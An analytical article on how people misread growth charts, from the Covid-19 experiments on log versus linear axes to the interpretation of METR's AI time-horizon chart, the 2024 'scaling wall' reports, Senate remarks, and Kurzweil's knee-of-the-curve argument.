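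The regressions imply that 84% of the linear group answered the first question correctly, against 41% of the logarithmic group. For the invented disease, the shares were 92% and 10%. Guessing would produce about 50% correct answers, so 10% suggests a consistent misreading. Deaths grew by a larger number in the later period but by a larger percentage in the earlier one, which makes the earlier part of the line steeper on a semi-log chart. Most of those who answered wrongly probably compared slopes, and so chose the period with the higher growth rate instead of the one with the larger increase in deaths.

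The logarithmic group also forecast deaths less accurately. Romano and colleagues counted a forecast as accurate if it fell between about 49,000 and 63,000 deaths, a range they set with a statistical model. The true figure was 54,256. About 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group were within the range, and the logarithmic group's forecasts were higher. Romano and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Menge and others that logarithmic scales can mislead ecologists. They also cite a study by Ryan and Evers, carried out a week after their own, which confirmed that members of the public struggle with these scales.

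In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020 to test whether the axis also changes what people want done. A third saw cumulative cases on a linear axis, a third saw them on a logarithmic axis and a third saw no chart. All three groups gave the same support to confinement and expected it to last about as long. The charts may have made no difference because opinion had already settled. More than half of the respondents gave confinement the maximum score of 10, and most had probably seen both kinds of chart in the news.

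Romano and colleagues reported the opposite, that the axis altered policy preferences. By their account, people who saw the linear chart worried more about health and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but were less supportive of closing them in the first place and less willing to wear masks. However, when the study simply compared the two groups, none of these differences reached the usual 5% threshold of statistical significance. The differences in policy views appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including whether each person had read the chart correctly. The chart had changed those answers, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create a spurious difference. On this reading, the American and Canadian results both suggest that the axis had little effect on opinions. They don't conflict on understanding either, because Sevi and colleagues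 did not test it.

The first evidence in favour of logarithmic axes comes from a forecasting experiment. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021), 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of outbreaks of invented viruses and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Each person saw 20 charts, one for each combination of five growth rates, a linear or logarithmic axis, and an axis limit of 1,000 or 10,000. The longer axis imitated news charts that plot a country early in an epidemic beside one much further ahead.

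At the lowest growth rate, an average of 31% a day, estimates from the semi-log charts were close to the truth and clearly better than those from the linear charts. They were also better at 34%. At 36% and above, people underestimated on both axes, and the linear chart was clearly worse only when its axis ran to 10,000, which made the early part of the curve look flat. The range of the logarithmic axis made no difference. The curves were not strictly exponential, because Hutzler and colleagues imitated the real pandemic by having the growth rate fall from 100% a day to between 22% and 29% by the end. The line therefore became less steep even on a semi-log chart.

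Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that the earlier experiments disagreed because they had asked people to do different things. They tested 95 students in Vilnius, about half studying foreign languages and half computer science. Each student saw invented case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic on either a linear or a logarithmic axis, then answered three questions about what the chart showed and two about what would happen next. The table compares the results for four of these questions with those of Romano and colleagues.

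| Study | Question | Correct, linear axis | Correct, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romano and colleagues | In which period did deaths rise more? | 84% | 41% |
| Romano and colleagues | A similar question, for an invented disease | 92% | 10% |
| Romano and colleagues | How many deaths will there be in a week? | 41% | 30% |
| Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
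| Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | When did Spain's daily cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | How did the gap between two countries change? | 93% | 54% |
| Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

Students read the data much better on a linear axis, but a logarithmic axis made it much easier to see which path the Czech Republic was on. The most common reading error, made by many students, was to read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic axis as 500, when it is about 300. The Czech curve was still low on the linear chart and looked more like Finland's small outbreak, but on the logarithmic chart its slope matched Spain's, and students could answer without reading the axis.

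The fifth question asked for the number of new Czech cases on day 10, and the correct answer was 640. Students with the linear chart averaged about 350, too low by a factor of 1.8. The study's regression implies that those with the semi-log chart averaged about 1,100, too high by a factor of 1.7. So the logarithmic axis removed the underestimation without making the average answer more accurate, although a few very high answers could have raised the semi-log average.

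In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend scatterplots, sometimes by pointing to a position and sometimes by giving a number. People extended straight trends precisely and with little bias. According to Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, the logarithmic axis reduced the usual underestimation of exponentials, and people overestimated them only when the points had no noise.

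The distinction between reading a curve and extending it explains most of the disagreement, but not why the logarithmic axis made forecasts worse in the American study and better in the one by Hutzler and colleagues. The most likely reason is that the growth of US deaths was slowing by mid-April 2020, so the line on the semi-log chart had begun to flatten, and anyone who continued its earlier slope forecast too many deaths. Exponential growth bias would have helped readers of the linear chart, because deaths rose by about 2,200 a day over the following week, and continuing the curve almost straight would have given a forecast close to the truth.

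Semi-log charts also magnify small slips. On a chart 10 centimetres tall whose axis covers five factors of ten, a one-millimetre slip changes the value by 12%, which is enough to move a forecast from the middle of the accurate range in the American study to its edge. On a linear axis of the same height that runs to 100,000, the same move would take a slip of more than six millimetres. Another difference is that Hutzler and colleagues explained logarithmic axes to their volunteers before the test, while Romano and colleagues did not.

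A little teaching seems to help. After the first round of questions, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed their students two slides about how to read the chart, then asked the same questions again. Among those with the semi-log chart, the share of computer science students who read Spain's value correctly rose from 35% to 89%, but among language students it rose only from 50% to 58%. Among students with the linear chart, the share who chose the right path for the Czech Republic rose from about 61% to 93%. No group answered twice without seeing the slides, so the improvement may partly come from a second, more careful look. Before the slides, the computer science students had done no better than the language students, although they were more confident in their answers.

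### From epidemics to AI

Only one of these studies, Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), is about AI. Its two experiments tested whether exponential growth bias and wishful thinking affect how people judge AI. According to *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, an article from the University of Kansas, Meikle's employer, several hundred participants in the United States answered questions about how humans and AI systems might interact decades from now. The experiments found that people underestimate what AI will be able to do because they underestimate exponential growth. People also rejected the unwelcome implications of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. The article gives no effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the bias but not its size.

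Meikle illustrates exponential growth bias with a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times. Most people's instinct is to take the billion, although the penny overtakes it at the 37th doubling. The university's article on the bias understates the final sum by a factor of a million, giving it as more than $184 billion when 2^64 pennies is about $184 quadrillion.

Whether the participants were wrong about AI depends on Meikle's stated assumption that AI has progressed exponentially, in tandem with computing speed. A penny doubles because that is the rule of the problem. Computing power may also double on schedule, but each doubling lowers a model's loss only slightly. Someone who expects capabilities to grow more slowly than computing power may be showing the bias, or may be correctly expecting diminishing returns. An experiment can distinguish the two only if it tells participants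 how fast a particular measure will grow, as Keren did with inflation, and then asks them to estimate its value.

The finding about unwelcome implications does not depend on that assumption, and it is the more troubling of the two findings for people who make charts. If people reject a conclusion that follows from a growth rate they chose themselves, a better axis will not help them. In the Covid-19 surveys, too, the choice of chart greatly affected what people read from it but had little effect on what they wanted.

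Of this evidence, the reading errors are the most likely to apply to AI charts, because they come from the axis rather than the subject matter. On METR's semi-log chart of time horizons, a point halfway between 1 hour and 10 hours stands for about 3.2 hours, but many readers will take it for 5 or more. They may also read the gains from 3 to 30 minutes and from 3 to 30 hours as equal, though the second is 60 times as large in human working time. The students in Vilnius made such errors whatever they studied, which suggests that technical readers can make them too.

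A linear axis would create the problem that Hutzler and colleagues found with their longer axis. On a chart 10 centimetres tall that ran up to a horizon of 40 hours, GPT-4's four minutes would be less than a fifth of a millimetre above the bottom. Every model before 2025 would seem to have achieved nothing, and the curve would then seem to rise suddenly.

How people would extend METR's line is harder to predict. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every four months, and people extend it as participants extended the 1975 number series. After a year the horizon would be 320 hours, but with a β of 0.2 they would expect about 61. The semi-log chart should prevent most of that error, since the line is nearly straight and people extend straight lines well. The chart might cause some overestimation instead, though perhaps less than among the students in Vilnius, because METR's points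 are scattered around the trend.

When an epidemic's growth is slowing, as it was in the United States in April 2020, overestimation is the more serious error. METR's series has instead risen faster than its original seven-month doubling trend. A reader who overestimated, as people usually do with semi-log charts, might therefore have forecast it better than one who simply extended that trend. That would have been luck, and the same tendency would lead to a serious error if the trend flattened.

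The pandemic was also an unusual setting for studying charts. Doubling took days, so readers saw within a week whether they had been right, and newspapers printed both kinds of axis every day. AI trends double over months, their units are unfamiliar, and few people get regular feedback on their forecasts. Readers may therefore do worse than the participants in these studies. But they may have weaker prior opinions about AI than Canadians had about confinement in April 2020, in which case the choice of axis could influence their views more.

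The experiments also always had a known correct answer, either from the formula that produced the data or from the deaths that followed. AI forecasts have no agreed formula, so every reader is in the position of Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants, who had five numbers and no rule. A forecast below the exponential continuation is evidence of bias only if growth does stay exponential. The people in these studies were mostly students, volunteers from social media and members of online panels, so the results are weak evidence of how lawmakers or investors read charts.

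People may find charts of pretraining loss easier to extend because loss falls, and they handle decreasing exponentials better than increasing ones. But they need to know that the loss has a floor. The Parisian children had particular trouble with curves that fall and level off, and only about a fifth of them kept the line flat. Adults who extend a loss curve by eye could make the same mistake. Wording can also help, whichever axis a chart uses. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, describing an epidemic by its doubling time instead of its daily growth rate cut the share of people who underestimated it from 90% to 67%.

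None of these experiments tested charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis, such as some charts of model performance against computing power. If people make the same reading errors there, they will read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 units of computing power as about 500 instead of about 300. More seriously, they will think the next improvement takes no more computing power than the last one.

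## How have journalists and lawmakers misread AI growth charts?

Participants in the experiments extended curves whose correct continuation was known, but newspaper readers and legislators have had no such check. In the best-documented public cases, people usually misread what a chart's vertical axis measured, and few confused one kind of curve with another. The main exception came in late 2024, when many people mistook the slow gains of a power law for the end of progress.

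### The "wall" of November 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported within days of each other that the main method of improving AI was running into trouble. In an article republished by NDTV, Bloomberg cited two people familiar with OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, who said that it had missed the company's desired performance and was a smaller step up than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. Bloomberg also reported that Google's next Gemini was below internal expectations, and that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the older Opus, but by less than its size and cost warranted. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*).

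Neither article used the word "wall". The Decoder, an AI news site, put it in a headline about Sutskever's remarks. Futurism's *The AGI bubble is bursting a little bit* took its title from a comment that Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made in the Bloomberg article. Futurism also changed Bloomberg's comparison, writing that Orion had improved on its predecessor by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, where Bloomberg had used GPT-3.5.

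That mistake makes an ordinary result look like a failure. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3. Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, took about ten times as much as GPT-4. Under a power law, the percentage fall in loss depends on the factor by which computing power grows, and a tenfold increase is 54% as large as a 70-fold increase on a logarithmic scale. Even if training had gone exactly as the law predicts, Orion's gain over GPT-4 would have been only a little over half of GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.

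The reporters could not compare Orion with the law's predictions because no company had published its loss figures. The table shows how much loss should fall according to the two best-known scaling laws. The 2022 column starts from a model the size of Chinchilla, and the predicted fall would be smaller for larger models.

| Increase in computing power | Fall in loss under the 2020 law | Fall in loss under the 2022 formula |
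|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% | 3.7% |
| 70 times | 19% | 6.0% |
| 1,000 times | 29% | 8.2% |

The last row matches a forecast in the Bloomberg article. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said training a leading model would cost $100 million in 2024 and $100 billion in the coming years. If all the extra money went on computing power, this thousandfold increase would lower the loss by less than a third, even under the law that predicts the larger drop. An investor could reasonably find that disappointing, but it would not mean the law had failed.

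The insiders compared the new models with older ones and with the companies' hopes. To show a real shortfall, they would have needed to say that a model's loss was higher than the scaling law predicted for its computing power. The strongest hint of one was that Orion did poorly on unfamiliar coding questions, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it on. The scaling laws assume that a model has enough training data, so a model without enough can do worse than they predict.

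OpenAI's own figures, published two years later, show no such shortfall. GPT-4.5's loss was 3.1% lower than GPT-4o's, close to what the 2022 formula predicts for ten times the computing power. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measured loss on its own code, where the lowest achievable loss differs from that for ordinary text, and has not said how much computing power it used to train GPT-4o.

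Sutskever's claim fits the data better than the headlines did. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss stayed flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with GPT-4.5 the only real exception. Plotted by date, that loss would have looked like a plateau. But if gw is right that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, a power law would produce the same plateau, because its input had stopped growing. GPT-4.5, whose loss clearly fell, was also the one model of that period known to have used far more computing power.

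Headline writers who used the word "wall" made two of the misreadings. They treated ordinary diminishing returns as a halt, and they inferred the progress of AI as a whole from that of pretraining. Hu and Tong had reported the reason not to make the second inference. Most of their article was about test-time compute, in which a model uses more computing power on each answer. OpenAI's o1 had already shown what this could do, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was calling it a second scaling law.

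Progress on most measures then sped up. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to around the release of the first reasoning models, so it had probably begun when the "wall" stories came out. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, but the company's pretraining loss kept falling, and OpenAI's eventually did too. Raschka, who had argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing, thinks it only seemed to be because reinforcement learning was getting the attention.

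The original articles were more accurate than their retellings. Bloomberg correctly wrote of "diminishing returns" and quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who expected models to keep improving but doubted the pace. It also quoted Amodei, who called scaling laws "empirical regularities" that he would bet on without being certain. Bloomberg did suggest that the setbacks raised doubts about heavy AI investment and about reaching human-level systems. But that conclusion depends on how much progress came from pretraining and how much could come from elsewhere.

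### Moore's law and the METR chart

People have misread METR's chart of time horizons in the other direction, seeing more in it than it measures. In April 2026 the New York Times published a long article about the chart, which also appeared in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). The article begins with Moore's law, says an exponential curve lies behind every technological revolution, and presents METR's chart as the one behind AI.

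The two charts look alike because each shows a nearly straight line on a semi-log scale over many doublings. But a transistor count is a physical measurement, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. The estimate depends on which tasks METR chose, whom it timed and which curve it fitted. The article also says that Gordon Moore predicted a doubling every year and that his law held for more than 50 years, but Moore changed the period to two years in 1975. His doubling time got longer and METR's has got shorter, so neither history supports extending a single rate for decades.

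The comparison with Moore's law encourages people to mistake growth over time for a property of the technology. Moore's law lasted while chip makers kept producing and investing more each year, and AI's growth has also depended on rising inputs. Nguyen and Fithian mention the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's comparison with the Keeling curve, which records the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The Keeling curve has the same weakness as a guide to measurement, but most people know that carbon dioxide rises because people keep emitting it, so few would extend the curve without asking about emissions.

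The New York Times article also misdescribes the vertical axis in two ways. It says that the length of task an agent could complete "reliably" was doubling every seven months, although METR's headline figure is for tasks that a model fails half the time. And it introduces the time horizon as a measure of how long an agent can work before getting stuck, when METR measures how long the task takes a person.

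Further down, the article corrects some of these impressions. It says the chart covers only programming and AI research and doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace. It also cites an MIT Technology Review article that called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told the magazine's reporter, Grace Huckins, that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. The journalist Derek Thompson, who quotes the remark, talked to METR's staff and then wrote his own list of myths about the chart. He concluded that AI would be more chaotic than sceptics believe and less important economically than most enthusiasts predict.

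### METR's corrections

In January 2026 METR published a list of clarifications by one of its time-horizon paper's main authors. He wrote it because he thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

The vertical axis shows time horizon, which is "the amount of serial human labor [AIs] can replace" at a 50% success rate, not the length of time an AI can work alone.

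A model's 50% horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand it every shorter task. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially if mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and its odds of success fall by 45% each time the task length doubles, the invented slope used earlier for a two-hour model. It would have at least a 95% chance of success only on tasks of about 32 minutes or less.

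*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a page on the website of the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, explains why a 50% success rate can seem very useful to one user and useless to another. A researcher can check the agent's results and discard the failures. A company that sends the output straight to customers needs a success rate of 95% to 99.9%, depending on the field. Programmers who use AI mostly work as the researcher does, which may be why the chart matches their experience better than that of other professions.

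Time horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the model has to use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models saw poorly. At that ratio, a model that handles five-hour software tasks would handle screen tasks of only three to eight minutes. A METR author estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

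Even within software, the time a task takes a human can be a poor guide to whether a model can do it. OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs with real prices, and the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed. Price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs, and METR's author did not know why it failed to predict success.

He also warned against reading too much into single data points. METR had published a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. It therefore makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, though AI companies compete over such gaps.

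Job forecasts based on time horizons need another correction, because doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can do. If an AI needs half as many human interventions, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. METR's experiments show how loosely time horizons and productivity can be connected. In a randomised trial in 2025, software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. In early 2026 METR estimated a speed-up of about 20%, after time horizons had grown several-fold.

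METR's author stood by the main result, a long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months, and by the forecast it implied, a horizon of 167 working hours (about a month) in 2030. Errors in individual measurements barely affect the slope, because the tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. He admitted one exception, which his colleague Tom Cunningham had pointed out. Most of the longest tasks had no human timings, so METR could have misjudged their length and therefore how much progress sped up in 2025.

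The horizon has kept growing exponentially since then, but at a faster rate. By late November 2026 the reported horizon was about a work week, roughly two doublings short of a work month (167 hours). Models would reach a month-long horizon in mid-2027 at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, or in early 2028 at the old pace. A forecaster who trusted the trend in METR's original paper therefore expected it roughly two years later than the recent pace implies. Critics who called the chart hype were mostly disputing claims about what a horizon means, and the pace was faster than METR had forecast.

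### What the critics got right

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus distinguished METR's paper, which made no claim about tasks in general, from the social media posts that did. He found no posts that considered whether a result from software might not extend to the rest of human thinking. One reason he suggested it might not is that developers can generate large amounts of extra training material for software, because a computer can check whether code works. This is much harder in fields without such a check.

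Later evidence has supported him on this point, including the 40-fold to 100-fold gap for screen tasks and METR's November 2026 test, in which models could not design a useful new evaluation. Extending the software trend to all jobs means inferring the growth of one quantity from that of another. This mistake has nothing to do with power laws, since the inference would still be wrong even if the trend on METR's own tasks were a perfect exponential.

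Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticized the measurement itself. It argued that METR tested models on unrealistic software tasks, which METR had admitted, and timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers, which METR had been less open about. The New York Times quoted a similar critique by the researcher Nathan Witkin, who called the evaluation "a hair's breadth from being totally useless".

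These objections weaken some uses of the chart much more than others. If the sample of professionals was unrepresentative, a claim such as "this model can do a five-hour task" would be unreliable, but the doubling time would hardly change, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed. Unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem, because models may improve faster on tidy tasks with clear instructions than on ordinary work. The doubling time would then be correct for METR's tasks but too short for ordinary work.

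Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure that difference. OpenAI and Google had published figures on the length of tasks that AI completes in their own work. At an 80% success rate, Naam found that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, because the horizons were estimated from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index rather than measured directly by METR.

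A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI's performance on real work trailed the benchmark but improved at the same rate, it would reach today's benchmark level in about a year and a half at the recent pace. Naam reports instead that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026, so the gap was widening. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI's staff may have given AI harder work as it improved. But if the pattern continues, the two measures have different doubling times, and adding a fixed delay to the benchmark trend would not predict performance on real work.

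Naam's evidence shows that people go wrong when they use the tasks in METR's chart as a stand-in for a job. It does not show that the chart is wrong about those tasks, despite the title of his piece.

### Seven months in the Senate

By February 25, 2026, the chart had reached the United States Senate, where Senator Bernie Sanders said that the length of tasks "AI can complete is doubling roughly every 7 months" and credited the figure to METR (Congressional Record, 2026).

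The number came from METR, but Sanders left out that the tasks were mostly in software, that their length was measured in human working time, and that the models failed half of them. Without those facts, a listener would probably think that AI was doubling its ability at all kinds of work. Sanders continued, "And it is not just what AI companies are saying", which suggested that METR, a nonprofit that tests the companies' models, was an AI company itself.

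He then turned to jobs. A report he had released as the senior minority member of a Senate committee found that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, including those of 47% of truck drivers and 89% of fast-food workers. He did not say that these figures followed from METR's, but he gave no other measure of how fast AI was improving, and METR's tasks involve no driving or cooking. This is another case of inferring the growth of one quantity from that of another, though listeners had to make the inference themselves.

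Sanders understated the pace of AI progress in his speech, since estimates of the doubling time for models released in 2025 were already closer to four months than to seven. The same sentence also made that progress sound broader than the evidence allowed.

In another passage, Sanders confuses the size of a change with its speed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had predicted that the AI revolution would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Sanders multiplied the two and said that AI would have 100 times the impact. A change ten times as large that takes a tenth of the time has ten times the total impact, but the amount of change per year is 100 times as large. The distinction matters for policy because the total determines how much a government must adapt to, and the yearly rate determines how quickly. Sanders also said that investment in AI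 would increase billionaires' wealth and power "exponentially", apparently meaning only that the increase would be large.

A month later, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centers. In his Senate office's announcement, Sanders called the "scale, scope and speed" of the change unprecedented but gave no rate. The U.S. Senate draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) doesn't cite METR or any growth curve. Its findings are mostly quotations from executives and scientists, including some predictions with specific timeframes. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, for example, expected AI to fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months.

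The bill does not misread a chart, but no chart of progress by date can show whether it would work. Sanders wanted to slow AI down so that democracy could catch up. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading large data centers until Congress had passed laws on safety, jobs and the environment. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without similar laws. Whether this would slow AI much depends on how much progress comes from computing power and how much from better algorithms, and a seven-month doubling time is consistent with almost any mixture of the two.

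Under the illustrative power law used earlier for time horizons, if computing power stopped growing, progress would slow by a little more than half but remain exponential. A senator would expect the moratorium to have no effect if they thought the seven-month doubling was a fixed property of AI, or to stop progress entirely if they thought progress came only from data centers.

The METR chart had some influence on this debate, although it does not appear in the bill. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped spur calls for a slowdown, including from Sanders and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, before the subject reached American front pages in summer 2026.

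Pretraining loss may be the next measure used in AI policy. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a given milestone. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a fixed limit on computing power would allow effective compute to triple every year. A limit on loss would avoid this problem, which is why a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers it. But reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, so a lawmaker who treated loss as a measure of what a model can do would make the same kind of mistake as people who extend software results to all jobs.

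### Ten models and a line to 2030

Academic work can misread growth curves too. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that advanced AI is more dangerous in an economy whose goal is endless growth. To show how fast AI is improving, they fitted an exponential to METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate and extended it to the end of 2030. They conclude that AI will then be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

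METR's file contained 32 models. O'Neill and colleagues plotted all of them but fitted the line only to the ten whose names include the letters "gpt". This left out every model from Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o1 and o3. GPT-3 is also missing, probably because METR's file has it under another name. Five of the ten are versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, and another is gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that OpenAI gave away and that was never its strongest.

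The selection hardly changed the slope. The ten models gave a doubling time of about seven months, and the researchers' separate fit to all 32 gave 6.8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.0 to 7.8. But the ten-model estimate is more fragile. GPT-2, from February 2019, is years older than most of the others and alone accounts for more than half of the spread in dates that determines the slope. METR's author wrote that it made little difference to the full series whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. In the ten-model fit, an error of that size could lengthen the doubling time from seven months to about nine, or shorten it to about six. With a nine-month doubling time, the growth projected from late 2025 to the end of 2030 would be about a quarter as large.

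The selection also removed the evidence that progress was speeding up. The ten models include none released between GPT-4o in May 2024 and August 2025, the period when the first reasoning models appeared and the trend became steeper. A single straight line across that gap looks reasonable because the points that would show the change in slope are missing.

As a result, the line runs well below the newest models. If GPT-5's horizon doubled every seven months from its release in August 2025, it would be about 600 times as long by the end of 2030. A projection of 200 times therefore implies that the fitted line, at GPT-5's release date, is at about a third of GPT-5's real horizon. By November 2026 the line reaches about 38 times GPT-4's horizon, while a horizon of one work week is 600 times GPT-4's four minutes. Those figures mix two success rates and two sets of tasks, but that probably doesn't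 explain all of the 16-fold difference. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, GPT-5's horizon would grow about 260,000-fold by the end of 2030. That number isn't credible either, but it shows how much the forecast depends on the doubling time.

The phrase "5,000 times more capable" is also misleading, because the quantity that grows 5,000-fold is the length of a software task. With the same invented slope as before, GPT-4's 80% horizon would be about 48 seconds, and 5,000 times that is about 67 hours. The projection is therefore that an AI in 2030 will have an 80% chance of completing a software task that takes a person less than two working weeks. That would be very useful, but few readers would guess it from the phrase. Nguyen and Fithian also find that a tenfold longer horizon can represent a small or a large gain in ability, which is another reason not to treat the multiple as a measure of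 capability. O'Neill and colleagues do say that it is not yet known whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

Their paper is also the only case here in which a power law could pass for an exponential. Alongside the projection, they show the doubling times of 12 AI measures, from training compute to patents. They began with 298 series, kept the 158 that met four conditions, and chose 12 of those as representative. The conditions included that the quantity was growing and that an exponential explained at least half of the variation in its logarithm (an R² of at least 0.5). The 12 measures can show how fast the growing measures grow, but they can't show that AI in general grows exponentially, because the filter removed the series that didn't.

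The threshold is also too low to distinguish an exponential from a power law. An exponential fitted in the same way to 12 years of an exact power law in time, t^n, has an R² of about 0.90 whatever the exponent, while the fit to METR's 32 models had an R² of 0.88. The researchers' test therefore could not have detected a power law. That doesn't mean time horizons follow one, and METR's series has sped up in a way that no rising power law in time would.

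Finally, the projection assumes that the inputs will keep growing. The same paper reports that the training compute of leading models doubles every 5.3 months and calls this growth a key driver of recent breakthroughs. If the horizon depends on training compute in the way those two doubling times imply, extending the line from November 2025 to the end of 2030 requires about 3,000 times as much computing power per training run. The paper's compute data end in August 2024, and the largest runs have grown more slowly since. O'Neill and colleagues themselves propose caps on the resources AI may use, and their projection would not hold under such caps.

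## What does "hockey stick" talk do to investors' forecasts?

Investors call a growth chart a hockey stick when its line runs almost flat for a long way and then turns sharply upward. The point where it seems to turn is called the "knee of the curve". Any exponential looks like this on a linear chart, even if its growth rate has never changed. Sometimes growth has recently changed pace, as both phrases suggest, but the shape alone gives an investor no reason to expect a higher growth rate than before.

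The evidence on how such talk affects investors' forecasts comes from past episodes, not from experiments.

### Why an exponential has no knee

Take an exponential y = k·r^t and multiply it by a constant c, which is what a chart maker does to the picture by changing the range of the vertical axis. The result is

c·k·r^t = k·r^(t + s), where s = ln c / ln r

Stretching the curve upward by a factor of c therefore gives the same picture as sliding it s periods to the left. If a company's revenue doubles every year, the apparent knee falls about ten years later on a chart whose axis runs to $1 trillion than on one whose axis runs to $1 billion, even though the data are the same.

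On a chart of exponential growth that ends at the latest value, the knee always seems recent. A quantity that doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated for time horizons, reaches 10% of its final height about 23 months before the right edge (7 × log₂ 10) and 1% almost four years before it. These intervals are the same whatever the starting value or the date of the chart.

| Chart drawn in | Value at the right edge (December 2020 = 1) | Line reaches 10% of its final height in |
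|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 1 | January 2019 |
| December 2022 | 11 | January 2021 |
| December 2024 | 116 | January 2023 |
| December 2026 | 1,250 | January 2025 |

An investor could easily find an event to explain the later take-offs. ChatGPT was released just before January 2023, and the first reasoning models came out a few months before January 2025. AI progress did speed up around January 2025, but the linear chart would show a take-off then even if it had not. On a semi-log chart, steady exponential growth is a straight line, which bends upward only if growth accelerates.

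The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) used the no-knee argument against the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose book of the same name says that exponential growth turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". According to the post, the knee will always appear near the right edge of the graph, so people will always think it has just happened.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil accepted that "an exponential looks the same everywhere" but argued that its consequences differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the network later grew from 10 million to 80 million, the curve looked identical, but the effect on the world was far greater.

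This is a reasonable defence, but it replaces the knee with a threshold that the curve alone does not show. For an investor, the threshold might be the revenue at which a company covers its costs, and finding it requires information about those costs as well as the revenue curve.

### Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity"

Kurzweil's book also contains a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis gives how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis gives how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, and the events fall close to a straight line. Kurzweil offered the line as evidence that the pace of change is accelerating.

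A straight line on a log-log chart is a power law. If the chart plots the wait for the next event against how long ago each event happened, a slope of 1 means the wait is always the same share of that time. If the share is one half, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by events 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The waits shrink to zero at the present, so the number of events per year grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite on the date the chart maker chose as the present.

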